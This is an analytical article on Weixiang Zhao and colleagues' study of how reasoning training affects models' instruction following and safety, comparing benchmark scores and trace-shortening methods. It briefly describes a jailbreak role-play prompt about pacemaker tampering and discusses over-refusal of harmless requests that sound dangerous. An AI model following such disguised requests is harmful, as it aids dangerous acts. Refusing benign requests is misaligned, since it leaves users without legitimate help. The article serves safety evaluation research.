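# Weixiang Zhao's study of what large reasoning models lose: helpfulness, safety and the length of thought

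## The study, its models and its tests

Large reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made these models well known in 2024 and early 2025, mainly through their scores in mathematics and programming. A developer usually makes one by training an existing language model further, which can damage abilities the model already had. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) examined whether training a model to reason at length weakens other abilities, such as doing exactly what a user asked or refusing to help with something dangerous. They concluded that it does, and that shortening or removing the reasoning recovers part of the loss.

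Weixiang Zhao, the first of four authors who share equal credit, did the work as a doctoral student at Harbin Institute of Technology in north-east China. His homepage listed July 2026 as the expected end of his doctorate and post-training as his subject, which covers whatever developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. His interests within that field include efficient reasoning, safety alignment and continual learning. Continual learning aims to teach a model new tasks without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of its ability to do old ones.

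Like the reasoning study, two of Zhao's earlier projects address the concern that a model can lose one skill unnoticed while gaining another. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language technology, lists both. The first, from 2024, is SAPT, a method for learning a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. For the second, a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors trained 95 models to play particular characters and found that the training made them less safe.

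### Traces, distillation and reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues define a reasoning model by the shape of its output. Given an instruction *x*, a language model produces a response *y*, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a reasoning model the response has two parts:

*y* = *y*<sub>CoT</sub> ⊕ *y*<sub>ans</sub>

The symbol ⊕ means that one string follows the other. The first string, *y*<sub>CoT</sub> (CoT stands for chain of thought), is the reasoning trace, which the authors also call the "thought". The second, *y*<sub>ans</sub>, is the final answer. A special marker closes the trace, so an experimenter can measure and grade the two parts separately, or insert the marker early to force the model to answer. A chat model has no separate section for thinking. It answers directly, though it may show some working if a user asks.

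Developers have two main ways of producing a large reasoning model. In large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a great many problems, and training makes high-scoring outputs, such as those that end in a correct answer, more likely. This doesn't require written reasoning for the model to copy. In distillation, a stronger model writes reasoning traces, and a weaker model learns to reproduce them token by token. Distillation is much cheaper and can work with surprisingly few examples, but what the model learns depends on what those examples contain. If they are all mathematics problems, they give it no practice at following formatting requests or refusing harmful ones.

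### Six reasoning models, four of them with a baseline

The study covers six reasoning models that anyone can download. The number in most of their names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama models from Meta.

| Reasoning model | Source model | Training in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distillation, 114,000 examples |
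| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation, 114,000 examples |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation, 1,000 examples |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Distillation, 800,000 examples |
| QwQ-32B | None named | RL, rewarding correct outcomes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | DeepSeek-V3-Base, not a chat model | Two RL stages, two supervised stages |

Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on each of the four distilled models and on its source model, the chat model from which its developers started. DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for all four, but their training data differ a good deal. According to the preprint's appendix, the OpenThinker examples cover mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, and their makers checked the traces for correctness. The developers of s1.1-32B used only 1,000 examples, while DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Llama-70B on 600,000 reasoning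 examples and 200,000 general ones.

These differences limit what the comparisons can show. OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B share a source model, so a gap between them must come from how their developers trained them. R1-Distill-Llama-70B differs from the other three in size, model family and data mix, so its results can't be attributed to any one of these. More generally, a before-and-after comparison captures everything that fine-tuning did to a model. A lower score afterwards might come from the habit of reasoning at length, or from a narrow set of examples that overwrote earlier lessons, which is the catastrophic forgetting of Zhao's other work. The study has no control model, fine-tuned from the same chat model on the same questions but with short answers, to separate these two causes.

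The study has no scores for the two RL models from before their reasoning training. Zhao and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, a raw text predictor not yet tuned for conversation. They name no source model for QwQ-32B, although one case study in the preprint compares its answer with that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They acknowledge the gap and explain that developers had not released intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), so they had nothing suitable to compare. They instead varied the amount of reasoning in the finished models and measured how the scores changed. This experiment is useful, but it measures what reasoning does for a model already trained to rely on it, rather than the effect of that training.

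Later open models allow a better comparison. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, includes the "think" and "instruct" versions of OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained both versions from the same base. Although neither version was trained from the other, comparing them holds the starting point fixed, which no comparison in the Harbin study does for QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1.

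### What the six benchmarks ask

Zhao and colleagues call the abilities a reasoning model might lose "foundational capabilities". They divide these into helpfulness, which they measure with four benchmarks, and harmlessness, which they measure with two.

**MMLU-Pro** is an exam of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many disciplines, scored by the percentage answered correctly. A typical question might give the temperature and volume of a gas and list ten pressures to choose from. Zhao and colleagues give no worked examples but prompt for step-by-step working, so a chat model also does a little reasoning on this test.

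**LiveBench** is a collection of tasks whose makers keep replacing the questions so that models cannot have memorised them. Zhao and colleagues leave out its mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks because they want to measure other abilities. (The separation is not complete, as MMLU-Pro includes plenty of mathematics and physics.) They keep the tasks on data analysis, language comprehension and instruction following. A data-analysis task may ask the model to convert a table from one format to another. An instruction-following example in the preprint asks for the first five steps of installing a toilet, with a separator between steps and a fixed sentence at the end. An instruction-following response scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. On the other tasks, software compares the response with a reference answer and gives a score between 0 and 1.

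**IFEval** tests only instruction following, using requirements that a program can check, such as "Write in more than 400 words" or mentioning a keyword at least three times. The same all-or-nothing rule applies to each prompt. The scoring is objective but rather unforgiving, since a dull response of 410 words can pass where a thoughtful one of 390 fails. IFEval measures literal compliance, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that users would find the model much less useful.

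**MT-Bench** is a set of two-turn conversations. The first turn might ask for a travel article, and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence begins with the same letter. No program can grade these responses well, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, scores them from 1 to 10. All the other benchmarks are scored out of 100, so MT-Bench figures look small beside them.

**StrongREJECT** consists of undisguised harmful requests. The preprint's appendix includes one such request, about using a deodorant can as a flamethrower. **WildJailbreak** provides disguised requests, known as jailbreak prompts. In the preprint's example, the user sets up a role play about security research on medical devices, invents a responsible young man named Alex, and then asks for ways to tamper with a pacemaker. The score on both benchmarks is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model turned down, as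 judged by GPT-4o.

GPT-4o judges whether a response is safe by two different rules, which the preprint prints in full. For StrongREJECT, it records whether the model explicitly refused and rates how convincing and specific the response was. A response with no specific, helpful information also counts as a refusal. For WildJailbreak, GPT-4o sorts responses into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and any direct attempt at an answer is full compliance "regardless of how accurate or relevant the answer is". A bungled attempt at a harmful answer can therefore count as safe on StrongREJECT and unsafe on WildJailbreak. If training or a change of prompt makes a model less coherent, its StrongREJECT score could rise for that reason alone. The preprint does not specify how partial refusals count toward the WildJailbreak rate.

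GPT-4o also labels each WildJailbreak reasoning trace as safe or unsafe. The unsafe label covers harmful and dangerous content, but also flawed logic, implicit bias, misinformation and failure to consider ethical implications. A trace can therefore be labelled unsafe for flawed logic even if it contains no dangerous details.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Both safety benchmarks measure the refusal rate on harmful prompts, so a model that refused every message would score 100 on both. Suppose two models each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests. The study would give them the same safety score even if one refused 2 of 100 harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and the other refused 60. Most people would say that the first is the better model and that the second has learned to react to alarming words.

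Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. The four helpfulness benchmarks partly test for it, since a model that refused everything would fail them all. But their questions seldom sound dangerous, so a model that refuses requests because of a few frightening words would not score lower on them.

Zhao and colleagues could have used WildJailbreak to test whether models refuse harmless requests. The dataset, which has 262,000 prompts with responses, deliberately includes benign prompts that resemble harmful ones in form, to counter exaggerated caution. Zhao and colleagues mention these prompts in their appendix but report no separate score for them. The rubric they gave GPT-4o also illustrates refusal with harmless questions, one about smashing a piñata and one about killing time at an airport. The group already knew about the problem. AdaSteer, a 2025 paper by Zhao and his co-authors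 on defending models against jailbreaks, which appears on the *Weixiang Zhao* page, lists false rejections of benign inputs among the drawbacks of existing defences. The missing score matters most for any claim that a change has made a model safer, because a higher refusal rate can mean better judgement or just more refusing.

The tables also give a single number for each model and benchmark, with no margin of error. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so repeating a test can give a slightly different score. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* reports averages over three runs for this sort of reason. Without repeats, differences of a point or two in the Harbin tables deserve little weight.

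### The preprint and the conference paper

Zhao and colleagues posted the preprint on 23 March 2025 and a revision on 19 November. The revised paper, *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), passed peer review for AAAI-26, a large general AI conference held in Singapore in January 2026, and appeared in the proceedings that March. The conference paper adds three authors from the company SERES and no longer lists Tat-Seng Chua of the National University of Singapore, who supervised Zhao's stay there as a visiting student.

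The more important change is that the conference version drops the two RL models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which were in the preprint's main results table. Every reasoning model in the table now appears next to its source model. QwQ-32B still appears in later tables, which cover the length and safety of its traces and the effects of altering them. The nine pages in the proceedings contain no score for DeepSeek-R1.

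Editing left inconsistencies in the conference paper. It still lists DeepSeek-R1 among the evaluated models and mentions models of up to 671 billion parameters. The abstract gives the range as 7 to 32 billion, although the main table includes the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The conclusion still attributes the loss of abilities to both distillation and reinforcement learning, but the main table no longer includes the RL models, so the direct evidence for a loss concerns only distillation.

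In a short limitations section, which the conference version also has and the preprint lacked, Zhao and colleagues write that their benchmarks do not capture open-ended dialogue or multimodal interaction, in which a model handles images or sound as well as text. They add that they tested particular checkpoints from three model families, and that other architectures need separate study, including the mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of a model's parameters work on any given token. DeepSeek-R1 uses this design, so they removed their only example of it when they dropped that model's scores. The design has since become common, and three of the four reasoning models in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* use it. Zhao and colleagues do not mention over-refusal or the missing baseline for QwQ-32B in the limitations section, though they discuss the baseline problem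 earlier in the paper.

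## Reasoning models compared with the chat models they came from

Zhao and colleagues found that the four distilled models scored below their source models in 21 of 24 comparisons. The table lists each source model above the models made from it.

| Model | IFEval | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Average of the six | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
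| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (source) | 67.84 | 7.94 | 54.44 | 36.34 | 95.21 | 10.70 | 57.32 | 42.50 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 34.20 | 7.33 | 39.04 | 20.81 | 37.29 | 12.45 | 35.94 | 52.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (source) | 77.26 | 8.32 | 67.07 | 53.85 | 95.00 | 13.30 | 64.95 | 51.27 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 54.16 | 8.16 | 58.13 | 45.47 | 46.04 | 5.80 | 48.53 | 72.73 |
| s1.1-32B | 37.34 | 7.98 | 43.77 | 34.42 | 49.38 | 4.90 | 41.48 | 71.27 |
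| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (source) | 89.83 | 8.11 | 70.54 | 60.30 | 95.63 | 19.50 | 69.48 | 52.37 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.89 | 8.03 | 71.57 | 54.09 | 89.17 | 28.25 | 66.48 | 66.90 |

The average of the six tests counts MT-Bench as a score out of 100. The last column is a separate average over reasoning tests.

The largest loss is in s1.1-32B, which was trained on only 1,000 examples. Its reasoning average rose from 51.27 to 71.27, while its average on the six tests fell from 64.95 to 41.48. On IFEval, the source model met every requirement in 77.26% of prompts, compared with 37.34% for s1.1-32B. Refusals of the openly harmful requests in StrongREJECT fell from 95.00% to 49.38%. The 23-point drop on MMLU-Pro is odd because the exam is partly mathematics and the model had become better at reasoning. Part of the loss may therefore lie in how the model delivers its answers rather than in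 what it knows.

OpenThinker-32B, which shares a source model with s1.1-32B, has a slightly higher reasoning average and lost much less helpfulness. It scored 54.16 on IFEval, almost 17 points above s1.1-32B, and 58.13 on MMLU-Pro, 14 points above. Models with similar reasoning ability can therefore lose different amounts of helpfulness. The loss also doesn't simply grow with the amount of fine-tuning, since the OpenThinker developers used 114 times as many examples. On StrongREJECT, however, the two models did about equally badly.

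R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined the least overall, with its average falling from 69.48 to 66.48. It gained a point on MMLU-Pro, and its largest loss was 13 points on IFEval. On WildJailbreak it refused 28.25% of the disguised harmful requests, up from 19.50% for its source model. Zhao and colleagues promise to explain this improvement, but the later passage compares the safety of traces with the safety of answers and doesn't explain the higher refusal rate. The 200,000 general examples in the model's training data may have helped, though the researchers don't test this.

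Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found nearly the same drop for the Llama pair in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, with IFEval scores of 90.38 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 78.74 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. An earlier version of s1.1-32B, s1-32B, scored 58.04, against 80.96 for its source model. OlympicCoder-32B, which was trained to reason about programming, lost a similar amount. All three distilled models also did worse on FollowBench, a second test of instruction following, by 9 to 13 points. Since both groups found it, the loss after distillation looks real.

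### What goes wrong in the answers

Zhao and colleagues break down the LiveBench score of R1-Distill-Llama-70B into three parts. Data analysis improved from 51.75 to 56.95, while instruction following fell from 85.36 to 71.94 and language comprehension from 43.79 to 33.11. They attribute the gain to code-formatted text in the training data, which resembles the tables and structured files in the data-analysis tasks. They think the scores fell because the model tends to overlook detailed instructions while reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from reading examples, and the paper doesn't test them experimentally.

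In the study's main example, a request about installing a toilet, the response had to end with a fixed sentence that included the words "I can give you next steps". R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote "I can give you the next steps", and the whole response failed under the all-or-nothing rule because of the added "the".

The model's trace partly supports the paper's diagnosis. It is about valves, wrenches and old wax, with no mention of the separators or the closing sentence. But the response contains both, so the model had not lost the instruction altogether. It made a copying error that arguably improved the user's English. Zhao and colleagues describe this kind of error as a main cause of the decline on IFEval, although the example comes from LiveBench and they don't count how often such errors occur. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline comes from near misses and how much from answers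 that ignore the user.

On MT-Bench, the distilled models lost more in the second turn, where the user asks for a follow-up or a revision, than in the first. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of weaker instruction following over several turns. But the overall losses are small, from 0.08 to 0.61 points out of 10. The paper also gives two MT-Bench scores for OpenThinker-7B, 7.33 in the main table and 7.58 in a later one, without explaining the difference. That difference is larger than the overall MT-Bench loss of either OpenThinker-32B or R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so those two losses could be noise. Some IFEval scores also differ between the two tables, but by less than 1.5 points, which is small compared with the IFEval losses of 13 to 40 points.

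### The cost in tokens

The distilled models also write far more text than their source models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the source model for s1.1-32B, averages about 350 tokens per response. The distilled model averages 3,348, about 9.6 times as many, with 2,711 tokens of reasoning and 636 of answer. OpenThinker-32B writes 8.1 times as much as its source model, OpenThinker-7B 7.7 times and R1-Distill-Llama-70B 3.1 times.

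These counts don't match the paper's summary of them. In the introduction, Zhao and colleagues write that s1.1-32B brings a 250% increase in inference costs (the cost of running the model). An increase of 250% would be 3.5 times the original cost, and they give no separate definition of cost that might explain the difference. In the same sentence, they report the model's loss on IFEval as 47.38%, but the scores in the table give a loss of 51.7%. Both errors understate the damage, so correcting them makes their case a little stronger.

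### Longer traces in the losing cases

To test whether long reasoning caused the declines, Zhao and colleagues split each benchmark's prompts into those on which a reasoning model did better than its chat baseline and those on which it did worse. They then compared the average length of the model's reasoning traces in the two groups. They made 20 such comparisons, covering five reasoning models on IFEval, MT-Bench and the two safety benchmarks.

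In 17 of the 20, the traces were longer where the reasoning model did worse. On MT-Bench, for example, s1.1-32B's traces averaged 2,095 tokens where it beat its source model and 3,455 where it did worse. Two of the three exceptions are on IFEval, where OpenThinker-7B wrote much longer traces in its winning cases (3,145 tokens against 2,215). Some of the 17 differences are slight. On WildJailbreak, OpenThinker-32B averaged 2,001 tokens in winning cases and 2,055 in losing ones. The comparison includes QwQ-32B, but the paper doesn't identify its chat baseline.

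The authors conclude that overly long reasoning may harm a model's performance on general tasks. Their comparison can't establish this, because the prompts in the two groups differ. A request with five formatting rules probably takes more thought than a request with one and is also easier to get wrong. Harder prompts could therefore cause both the long traces and the failures, even if the length did no harm.

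On the safety benchmarks, the long trace may be a result of complying rather than its cause. A model that refuses early in its trace has little left to work out, while one that complies goes on to plan its answer. The winning group on StrongREJECT must also be tiny, because the source models already refuse about 95% of those requests and a distilled model can do better only on the remaining 5% or so.

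A better test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the reasoning. Fu and colleagues did this on MathIF, their benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with added requirements that a program can check, such as answering without commas. Each time a small distilled model was about to end its reasoning, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue. As they raised the number of forced continuations from two to eight, the model met steadily fewer of the requirements. This is direct evidence that extra reasoning can make a model worse at following instructions, although the model was small and the extra reasoning was forced.

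In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues again extended the trace with "Wait", but then repeated the user's requirements just before the answer. Although the traces were longer, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every requirement rose from 43.81% to 59.29%. The share it solved correctly fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The harm to instruction following therefore seems to come more from the distance between the instruction and the answer, as they propose, than from length itself.

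Shortening a trace doesn't automatically help either. In *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) also noticed that wrong answers tended to be longer, but accuracy dropped notably when they stopped the model once its output passed a set length. This test is crude, since an output that stops early may contain no answer. On some mathematics tasks, though, the reasoning models did better when the researchers doubled the maximum length from 16,384 to 32,768 tokens.

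### Long reasoning or narrow training data

The other possible cause of the losses is narrow training data. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its refusals. Those examples did not teach long reasoning, so the fall in StrongREJECT refusals after distillation could be largely the same effect. The Harbin comparisons can't rule this out.

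The scores of the models trained with RL also suggest that long reasoning alone isn't enough to cause the losses. QwQ-32B writes traces of about 1,400 tokens on average, yet its six-test average is 67.99, three points above that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It refuses the same share of StrongREJECT requests (95.00%) and scores 75.60 on IFEval, less than two points lower. DeepSeek-R1 scores 83.92 on IFEval and 95.62 on StrongREJECT. Evidently a model can reason at length and still follow instructions and refuse openly harmful requests about as well as a chat model. RL may still have done some damage, since the study has no scores for these models from before the training, but it demonstrates a loss only for distillation.

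### Experiments with matched training

Separating the two causes requires training copies of one model on similar problems, with and without long reasoning. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this using only mathematics problems and Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had not yet gone through chat training. They trained one copy on solutions with full reasoning traces, which a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, had written in its thinking mode. They trained another on solutions that Qwen3-32B had written with thinking switched off. In both cases, they kept only solutions with correct final answers. The researchers trained a third copy with RL, rewarding it for correct answers.

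| Version of Qwen3-14B | Mathematics average | IFEval | Average of four non-reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning traces | 49.8 | 42.3 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuned without reasoning traces | 32.3 | 41.4 | 29.0 |
| Trained with RL | 53.8 | 70.0 | 53.2 |

This comparison is close to the control that the Harbin study lacks. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by about 27 points whether or not the examples contained reasoning traces. The copy trained without traces lost this much even though it gained less than five points in mathematics. The copy trained with RL gained the most in mathematics and lost nothing on IFEval.

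Training on traces did lower the score on MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time. The base model scored 67.7, the copy trained without traces 66.1 and the copy trained with them 38.2. This test accounts for most of the gap between the two fine-tuned copies in the last column. Long traces may thus do some harm of their own, but they can't explain the loss on IFEval in this experiment. The experiment is only a limited answer to the Harbin study because it starts from a base model and doesn't test refusals.

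Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later used much the same mathematics data in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been through chat training. After fine-tuning on solutions by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse across the board outside mathematics. Qwen also declined broadly, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. RL raised both models' mathematics scores, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

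Fu and colleagues also found some loss from RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measured how often it met every requirement on MathIF. The rate fell from 15.95% to 7.86% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and to 10.48% after RL alone. When they added a small reward for marking off the reasoning properly, the RL model reached 14.52%. The model did so badly before this training that these figures are weak evidence about a finished chat model, but they are a reason not to treat RL as harmless.

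The two methods have different effects because RL reinforces the model's own successful attempts, which keeps it close to what it would already have written, while fine-tuning pulls it towards another model's wording. Huan and colleagues measured this using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Fine-tuning changed the model's next-token predictions far more than RL did, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks.

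Cheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL strengthens every strategy that produces correct answers in training and largely keeps the model's existing preferences among them. Fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, so the model is likely to fail if a later task needs a different one. On this account, fine-tuning does more damage when teacher and student are poorly matched. Cheng and colleagues offer this as the reason Gemma forgot more than Qwen when both learned from a Qwen teacher.

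The training problems matter as well as the method. Boizard and colleagues had one teacher model answer the same prompts with and without reasoning, which produced 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then trained base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one kind of answer or the other. When the prompts covered many subjects, reasoning traces improved results on general open-ended tasks (IFEval and two reading-comprehension tests). Models of 3 billion parameters trained on the traces came close to models of 14 billion trained on plain answers. When the prompts were all mathematics, traces helped on those tasks only at 14 billion parameters. The published averages pool IFEval with the other two tests, so they don't isolate instruction following. They suggest, though, that a model can reason at length and still perform well on general tasks if its training examples are varied enough.

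Results from medicine are consistent with this. In *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, reasoning models usually outscored their instruct counterparts. The exception was the Ministral family, whose reasoning versions did worse on almost every dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. *Medmarks* does not establish why, but the possible causes it lists include catastrophic forgetting, too little reasoning training, and differences between the data used for the two versions.

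## What happens when the reasoning is removed, cut or summarised

Zhao and colleagues also examined the traces of finished models, then altered them to isolate the role of the reasoning. They began with safety, using GPT-4o to label the model's trace and its answer separately for each WildJailbreak prompt.

| Model | Safe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Unsafe trace, unsafe answer | Share of safe traces with unsafe answers | Share of unsafe traces with unsafe answers |
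|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 0% | 0.95% | 12.45% | 86.60% | 100% | 87% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.15% | 1.40% | 5.65% | 92.80% | 90% | 94% |
| QwQ-32B | 3.10% | 5.45% | 7.55% | 83.90% | 64% | 92% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 11.20% | 8.45% | 17.05% | 63.30% | 43% | 79% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unsafe traces are the main cause of unsafe answers. The results for R1-Distill-Llama-70B support this best: 79% of its unsafe traces ended in unsafe answers, compared with 43% of its safe ones. This is only a correlation, though, since a well-disguised request could produce both an unsafe trace and an unsafe answer. The table can't show even a correlation for OpenThinker-7B, because about 99% of its traces were unsafe, leaving very few safe ones for comparison. Those few all ended in unsafe answers.

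The researchers also conclude that traces are generally less safe than answers, but GPT-4o judged the two by different rules. A trace can count as unsafe for flawed logic alone. A "safe" answer means a refusal, because the two safe-answer figures in each row add up to the model's refusal rate.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, had already made a similar breakdown, judging both the trace and the answer with Llama-Guard, a Meta classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. They pooled responses from seven DeepSeek models, from 1.5 billion parameters up to R1 itself. On WildJailbreak, 82% of unsafe traces were followed by unsafe answers, compared with 12% of safe traces. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 61% and 4%. The link between trace and answer is much clearer here, but it is still a correlation, and testing for a cause requires changing the trace.

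### Four ways of changing the trace

All four of the Harbin group's methods use the special marker that closes a reasoning trace. In Zero-Thinking, the researchers put the marker directly after the user's request, so the model goes straight to its answer. In Less-Thinking, the model writes its whole trace. The researchers then cut it at 10, 20, 50, 60, 80 or 90% of its length, insert the marker and have the model answer from what remains.

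Summary-Thinking also starts from a complete trace. The researchers give GPT-4o the question and the trace, and ask it to shorten the trace while keeping the reasoning coherent. The model then answers from this summary instead of the original trace. Summary-Thinking-Plus puts the first sentence of the original trace before the summary, because earlier work on mathematics suggested that the opening of a trace strongly affects accuracy.

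| Model and mode | IFEval | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B, full trace | 32.72 | 7.58 | 39.04 | 20.81 | 37.29 | 12.45 |
| Zero-Thinking | 33.27 | 7.38 | 15.96 | 13.21 | 79.79 | 14.10 |
| Summary-Thinking | 28.10 | 7.47 | 42.66 | 12.48 | 50.83 | 8.70 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 28.83 | 7.66 | 42.61 | 14.57 | 37.50 | 8.05 |
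| OpenThinker-32B, full trace | 54.16 | 8.16 | 58.13 | 45.47 | 46.04 | 5.80 |
| Zero-Thinking | 37.34 | 8.03 | 44.43 | 19.43 | 88.54 | 9.40 |
| Summary-Thinking | 47.87 | 8.03 | 60.44 | 28.19 | 65.00 | 6.00 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 45.66 | 7.94 | 60.52 | 28.77 | 52.29 | 6.40 |
| s1.1-32B, full trace | 37.34 | 7.98 | 43.77 | 33.72 | 49.38 | 4.90 |
| Zero-Thinking | 42.33 | 7.91 | 48.38 | 30.56 | 64.79 | 11.15 |
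| Summary-Thinking | 54.16 | 8.14 | 69.61 | 44.16 | 53.96 | 4.70 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 54.34 | 8.04 | 69.92 | 44.23 | 52.29 | 4.75 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, full trace | 75.60 | 8.03 | 71.57 | 54.00 | 89.17 | 28.25 |
| Zero-Thinking | 63.22 | 7.33 | 41.17 | 38.91 | 99.17 | 89.10 |
| Summary-Thinking | 70.79 | 8.14 | 63.06 | 48.58 | 93.54 | 31.00 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 73.75 | 8.21 | 66.92 | 51.54 | 92.29 | 25.60 |
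| QwQ-32B, full trace | 75.60 | 8.51 | 72.94 | 68.64 | 95.00 | 10.65 |
| Zero-Thinking | 64.51 | 8.57 | 48.24 | 51.58 | 98.33 | 59.65 |
| Summary-Thinking | 77.26 | 8.57 | 76.07 | 66.64 | 93.33 | 11.60 |
| Summary-Thinking-Plus | 78.92 | 8.67 | 76.18 | 68.44 | 95.00 | 12.35 |

### Answers without any reasoning

Zero-Thinking raised every model's refusal rate on both safety benchmarks. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the rate rose from 28.25% to 89.10% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 10.65% to 59.65% for QwQ-32B, but by less than 7 points for the other three models. On StrongREJECT, the two OpenThinker models gained the most, at 42.5 points each.

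But the models became less helpful. R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell from 71.57 to 41.17 on MMLU-Pro and lost 12 points on IFEval, while QwQ-32B lost 25 points on MMLU-Pro and 11 on IFEval. All five models did worse on LiveBench. OpenThinker-7B scored only 15.96 on MMLU-Pro, not far above the 10 or so expected from guessing among ten options.

Given such a low score, OpenThinker-7B's 42.5-point gain on StrongREJECT may well overstate its improvement in safety, because that benchmark counts a useless answer as a refusal. On WildJailbreak, which doesn't, the model gained only 1.65 points. The smaller gain could also be because WildJailbreak disguises its harmful requests, which makes them harder to recognise.

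Under Zero-Thinking, which removes the reasoning, s1.1-32B improved from 43.77 to 48.38 on MMLU-Pro and from 37.34 to 42.33 on IFEval, so its traces were evidently lowering its scores. But its source model scored 67.07 and 77.26 respectively, which means that removing the trace recovered only an eighth of the loss on IFEval. Most of the loss should have disappeared if reasoning before the answer were the whole problem, so the result suggests that fine-tuning did lasting damage. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that IFEval scores fell just as far after training on solutions without traces. However, Zero-Thinking also forces the model into a format that may have been rare in its training, which could itself lower its scores.

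The 89.10% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B is odd for a different reason. Its source model refused only 19.50% of the WildJailbreak requests, so Zero-Thinking can't simply have restored an ability that reasoning had suppressed. Zhao and colleagues argue from case studies that the model is safer because it no longer follows its own unsafe reasoning. It might equally have become more likely to refuse anything unusual, and we can't tell which from refusal rates on harmful prompts.

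### Summaries and shortened traces

Under Summary-Thinking, MMLU-Pro scores rose in four of the five models, but IFEval scores rose in only two and LiveBench scores in only one. OpenThinker-32B lost 17 points on LiveBench. These results, from Zhao and colleagues' own table, don't support their claim that the models "consistently demonstrate improved performance on helpfulness".

s1.1-32B gained much more than the average when a summary replaced its reasoning trace. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.77 to 69.61, slightly above its source model's. Its IFEval score rose from 37.34 to 54.16, recovering about two-fifths of the loss. QwQ-32B improved by 3 points on MMLU-Pro and less than 2 on IFEval.

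The paper's introduction misstates these gains. It lists Summary-Thinking's improvements on IFEval as 59.74% for s1.1-32B and 4.44% for QwQ-32B, but those are the relative gains on MMLU-Pro under the Plus variant. On IFEval, the same variant improved s1.1-32B by 45.5% and QwQ-32B by 4.39%, so the mistake matters only for s1.1-32B.

GPT-4o saw the question as well as the trace, so it could have corrected a mistake or supplied a missing fact while summarising. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from brevity. The summaries did not help every model (R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost 8.5 points on MMLU-Pro), but a fairer test would have each model summarise its own reasoning.

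Zhao and colleagues suggest another explanation, that reducing self-reflection, in which a model goes back over and questions its own reasoning, may have helped. The summaries contained much less of it than the original traces of s1.1-32B, and this was the clearest difference between them. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to cut redundant detail, so we would expect less repeated checking whether or not it matters. They did not remove the self-reflection alone and measure the effect.

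Summary-Thinking-Plus, which restores the first sentence of the trace, beat the plain summary in 16 of 20 comparisons on the helpfulness tests, usually by a small margin. But on StrongREJECT, it lowered each OpenThinker model's refusal rate by about 13 points. OpenThinker-7B fell to 37.50%, almost exactly its rate with the full trace, so the restored sentence seems to cancel the summary's whole safety benefit for that model. In the preprint's example, that sentence only repeats what the user wants to know.

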